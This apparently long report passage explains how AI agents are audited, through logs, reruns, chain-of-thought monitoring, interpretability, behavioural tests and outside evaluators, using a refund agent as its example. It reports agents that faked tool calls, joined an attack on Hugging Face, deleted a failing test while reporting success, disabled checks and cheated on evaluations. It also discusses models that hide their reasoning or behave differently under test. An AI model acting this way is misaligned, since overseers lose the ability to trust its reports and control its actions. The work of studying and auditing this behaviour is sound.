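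Even with logs from every agent, the cause of a failure can be hard to find. Ren and colleagues report that on a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best results in the original 2025 study were 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step. Newer methods that trace dependencies between events have done better.

When an agent uses a command line, one log entry can cover many actions that matter to an auditor. Suppose the model runs `python settle_claims.py`, and the script opens 40 accounts and pays 37 refunds. The harness records only the command and whatever the script prints. If the model later changes or deletes the script, the log may not contain the instructions that ran. If `pay_refund` were a separate tool, the harness would have recorded 37 calls, each with an order number and an amount.

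The shop can recover some of this information by saving a copy of each script before it runs and having the operating system record which files and network addresses the script uses. The operating system doesn't record that a network message was a refund, so the payment system needs its own log.

### A test of fuller records

Shah and Kathrotia built a version of their logging system and tested it on 240 simulated runs, half of them harmless and half containing a planted fault. The six kinds of fault included lost restrictions, memories with too much authority, reused approvals and sub-agents that exceeded their permissions. They compared the system's records with two kinds that are more common: a log of tool calls, and traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software.

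| Records | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Proposed records, checked by code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Proposed records, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Code alone missed ten of the 120 faults. In those ten runs, a summary had left out a restriction but kept every name and number that code could search for. The links between inputs and outputs were the most useful part of the records. Without them, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

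The test favours the proposed system, because the researchers planted faults at the same boundaries where it records information. The test shows that ordinary logs can miss such faults, but not how often the faults occur in practice. The low overhead of recording is more likely to carry over to other systems. The average entry was 524 bytes, and the median time to write one was between 12 and 22 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of entry and about 82 microseconds for the eighth, compaction.

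### Why a rerun may not reproduce the run

An auditor could also try to fill gaps in the record by running the agent again. The same version of ordinary software usually gives the same result from the same input. Ren and colleagues point out that financial regulation relies on this, and on firms being able to inspect the written logic behind a decision. A language model, by contrast, produces probabilities for the next token, and the software running it usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities.

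In a loop, small differences accumulate, because each reply becomes part of the next input. If a model repeats its earlier choice 98% of the time at each step, an exact repeat of a 40-step run has a probability of

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

assuming that the steps are independent. In a workflow, the auditor can rerun one model call with its recorded input, and the code still determines which step comes next.

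Ren and colleagues describe a study that reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. Small models, with 7 to 20 billion weights, made the same decisions almost every time but were right only 20% to 42% of the time. Leading models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time, depending on the model and task. No model was both reliably repeatable and accurate, so a company can't simply choose a repeatable model to make audits easier.

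The web pages and customer accounts that the agent read may also have changed since the original run, and the vendor of a hosted model may have updated it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank that investigates its chatbot's mortgage advice months later. The bank first has to find out which model version and prompts were in use and who approved them. The paper proposes recording such changes and approvals in a permanent log covering the model's life, which would complement a log of individual runs.

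Even a complete record of the text may not contain everything that influenced the model. To save time, servers store intermediate calculations for text they have already processed. If the harness rolls back a failed attempt but the server keeps these calculations, the abandoned text can still affect the next reply. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which the leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding them fixed every case.

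The auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by running the recorded model replies and tool results back through the harness instead of asking the model for new replies. This shows whether the harness's permission checks give the same answers as in the record. It doesn't show how likely the model was to make a particular request. To estimate that, the auditor can rerun the step many times with the original model, if it is still available, and count how often the same request appears.

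### What the law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging for "high-risk" systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is for. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count, while the shop's refund agent probably would not.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing an agent's model or rebuilding its harness might count as such a change.

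*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The systems must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

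Article 12 therefore does not expressly require an agent's log to contain approvals, summaries, delegated tasks or chained hashes. A regulator could still argue that some of these are relevant to identifying risks. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that when people and AI do high-risk work together, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

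Technical standards may eventually give more detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company compliance guide, gives six months as the minimum time that organisations using high-risk systems must keep the logs under Article 26. An agent's memory could easily last longer than that, leaving an auditor with a stored claim but not the conversation it came from.

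Privacy law can limit how much a company keeps, since full traces contain customers' messages and account details. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes and keeping the full text in an encrypted store with restricted access. Nian and colleagues say it is unresolved which of these methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

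## Finding out why the model chose as it did

The trace of the $250 refund shows that the agent paid without asking staff, but the shop also needs to know why. The model may have misread the amount, overlooked the rule in the policy, or believed a customer who wrote that a manager had already agreed. Training may also have given it a habit of finishing quickly. Each cause needs a different repair. In the workflow, an auditor can read line 7 to see why a claim did or didn't go to staff, but in the loop that choice comes from a calculation over the model's weights and the context. To investigate it, an auditor can read what the model wrote before it acted, examine the calculation, or run the model on many cases and see what it does.

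### Reading the chain of thought

Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The refund agent might have written, before making the payment, that a manager had already approved the claim and that it didn't need to ask again. An auditor who found that sentence would have a likely cause and could address it by having the tool check approvals.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this text a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They argue that on hard problems a model has to write its reasoning down. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Suppose a model has 60 layers and a problem takes 500 operations, each depending on the one before. The model can't finish them in one pass, so it has to write down intermediate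 results and read them back, using the text as working memory. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they could manage without it, but they don't always do so.

Skipping an employee takes very little working memory, so the model can decide to do it without writing out its reasoning. The refund auditor therefore has to rely on the model's tendency to write its reasoning down anyway. A mention of a manager's approval in the text is useful evidence, but finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because the model may have left out the reasoning that mattered.

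Agents' transcripts and reasoning can reveal a lot about complicated misconduct. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI studying these records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A list of commands would have been much weaker evidence of that motive. The agents had also found ways to fake tool calls in their own transcripts, so conclusions like this depend on a log that agents can't alter. The investigation used roughly $400,000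 in free credits for running models, far more than a shop could spend on a disputed refund.

Korbak and colleagues consider the opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers currently train models. In reinforcement learning, they mostly score the result and leave the reasoning text alone, so the model gains little by making that text look good. Several changes could spoil this:

- Much more training of this kind could make the text drift away from readable English.
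- Developers could reward reasoning that looks tidy or harmless, and the model would learn to write it regardless of how it reached the answer.
- New designs could let models reason at length in numbers, without writing text.
- A penalty for length could lead a model to skip important steps. Cursor's training already penalises effort, which includes the amount of thinking.

A model could also hide its reasons deliberately if it could control what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) tests for this ability. The researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. On more than 13,000 tasks, the 13 models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The models often noted in their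 reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. One small open model's score fell more than tenfold during training.

A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when asked would probably also struggle to keep a plan out. But following instructions about lowercase letters is only a proxy for concealment, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the researchers don't know why control is so poor or whether it will stay that way. Even without such control, the reasoning can be incomplete, because an influence on the model's choice may never reach the text.

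Training might also produce reasoning that is open but biased. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple case, breaking the rule pays on average if

extra reward > chance of detection × penalty

If a violation earns an extra reward of 1 but has a 10% chance of being detected and penalised by 5, the agent gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, so training favours the violation. Baum argues that similar incentives can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning. The refund agent might write that the $100 limit applies only to cash. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, an auditor could read everything the agent wrote and still mistake its excuse for the reason it broke the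 limit.

Researchers can measure how often the text omits an influence by planting one. The shop could take claims that its agent refuses, add the line "A manager has already looked at this", and see which verdicts change. Then

omission rate = changed verdicts whose reasoning never mentions the line ÷ all changed verdicts

If 60 verdicts changed and the reasoning mentioned the line in 45 of those cases, the omission rate would be 15/60, or 25%. The shop would also have to rerun the original claims, since some verdicts change by chance. Korbak and colleagues cite several studies in which the reasoning text was incomplete. They add that such tests typically use simple questions and don't separate what a model must write down from what it merely tends to write down. Omission rates from these tests are therefore a poor guide to how much a model would leave out during a long agent run.

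*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, but reported to the user that the tests were converted. The deletion appeared in its reasoning, so an auditor with access to that reasoning could easily have caught it. In other cases, the agent reasoned that it should not disable tests and then disabled them anyway, so even clearly stated reasoning did not predict the action in these cases.

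A thin harness may give auditors more of the model's written reasoning to read, because the model has to work out the order of the steps itself and some of that planning will probably appear there. This partly makes up for the deleted code, but auditors can read it only once the agent is running. Written reasoning also tends to cover hard decisions better than routine ones. A model that has learned to run the tests first may do so without writing down why, a weakness that Christiano foresaw in 2023.

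### Examining the model's internals

An auditor who has the model's weights can study its calculations directly. The model's layers contain units called neurons, which each compute a number from their inputs. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent.

For years, many researchers thought that single neurons were too confusing to study. In one well-known image model, a neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. They therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the neurons.

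Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread this evidence. The famous neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Researchers had once found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of the same image model. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

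Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide technical support for the essay in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer of an open Qwen model at each token and set the others to zero. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons (about 8%) raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons and tested whether these predicted when the neurons would respond.

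An auditor would still have a lot to read. At 320 neurons per layer, a 1,000-token reply involves 320,000 neuron values in each layer. Stronger models make this worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest because it has so many more in total.

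To explain the refund, an auditor would have to find out which neurons made the model more likely to call `pay_refund` than `ask_staff`. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing causal chains, called circuits, directly through neurons. For the refund, a circuit might lead from neurons that respond to the word "manager", through others that represent permission, to the payment. The auditor could then switch off the permission neurons and see whether the payment became less likely.

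That would be good evidence about one payment, whereas line 7 of the workflow covers all of them. To get the same guarantee from the weights, the auditor would have to show that no circuit leads to an unapproved payment in any context. Researchers are very far from doing this for a large model. Even a neuron with a clear main function can occasionally do something else. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado mode".

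Some researchers doubt that the new work changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and the 90% estimate can both be roughly right because they measure different things, just as someone can know what most of the words in a contract mean without knowing what it obliges them to do.

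### Testing behaviour

Behavioural tests can help to identify a cause without the weights or the reasoning text. The auditor can restore the context from just before the payment and run the model 50 times with the customer's sentence about the manager and 50 times without it. If the agent pays without approval in 40 of the runs with the sentence and 2 of the runs without it, the sentence has a large effect, whatever the reasoning text contains.

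The shop can also estimate how often unapproved payments will happen. Suppose it tests 300 claims above $100 and the agent asks staff every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the shop handles 20,000 large claims a year, a limit of 1% still allows up to 200 unapproved payments.

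The trials must also be independent and resemble the cases the agent will meet. Ten claims tested 30 times each would be much weaker evidence than 300 different claims. If the test claims come from polite customers, the limit doesn't apply to people who try to talk the agent out of asking staff.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Baum argues that a model able to recognise alignment training could learn to follow safety rules during that training and ignore them during ordinary tasks. If the refund agent followed its rules only when it recognised a test, 300 successful tests would provide little assurance about how it would treat real customers.

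The tester must also be able to recognise a failure. An unapproved refund is easy to spot, but cheating on a task often isn't. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the UK AI Security Institute's capability evaluations. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that both human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable at detecting it. The benchmark avoids this problem by building shortcuts into its tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes one.

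Most real tasks have no such built-in detector. Meta's HackBench tests whether models can find the cheating in 169 records of research agents that had only a command line, as in the thinnest harnesses. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, a Chinese news report, describes the difficulty. The median record has more than a million characters. The records contain 264 commands on average, and typically only one is part of the cheating. The benchmark scores each model by

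*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of flagged commands that were cheating, and *R* is the share of cheating commands that the model flagged. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88%. A judge with both *P* and *R* at 65% would get about that score. It would miss about a third of the cheating commands, and about a third of the commands it flagged would not be cheating. Missed failures also raise the shop's upper limit on the failure rate. If a judge detects only half of all failures, 300 trials with no detected failure give a limit of about 2% instead of 1%.

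Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the December results.

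| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's summary doesn't specify whether all the models ran in the same harness, so the harness may account for some of the differences. It is unlikely to explain a gap of 62 points, because changing the harness on Harness-Bench, which measured success rather than cheating, changed the scores of nine of ten models by less than 10 points. But the harness could easily change the order of models with similar rates. Chance could too, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

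For a company using one of these models, the choice of model may therefore matter more than anything a reviewer finds in the loop's code. Switching from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 might reduce cheating a good deal without changing the harness.

### Who has access

The shop can read its own harness and test its own agent. But if it uses a vendor's model over the internet, it normally can't examine the weights, and the vendor may provide only a summary of the reasoning text or nothing at all. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show users the full text but made no recommendation. They worried that showing it would pressure developers to train the text to look safe, which would make it less informative.

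An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has both the weights and the full text. The studies by Tigges and colleagues and by inneratom-ai used open-weight models. For closed models, outsiders depend on whatever access the vendor grants.

That access grew in late 2026. Under the earlier terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its results. Anthropic has given the team's six members equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require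 some redactions but cannot veto publication, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

Assessors with this kind of access can use the company's own data to disagree with it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted information.

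OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. One of the pilot's questions is whether reasoning relevant to such subversion would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

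OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Apollo Research did obtain the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will be able to judge how much its findings cover.

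These assessors study a vendor's models in general, not the decisions of one customer's agent. If Apollo Research found that a model's written reasoning usually reveals attempts at subversion, the shop would have more reason to trust that reasoning. But the shop would still have to investigate the $250 refund by checking its own logs and running the model repeatedly.
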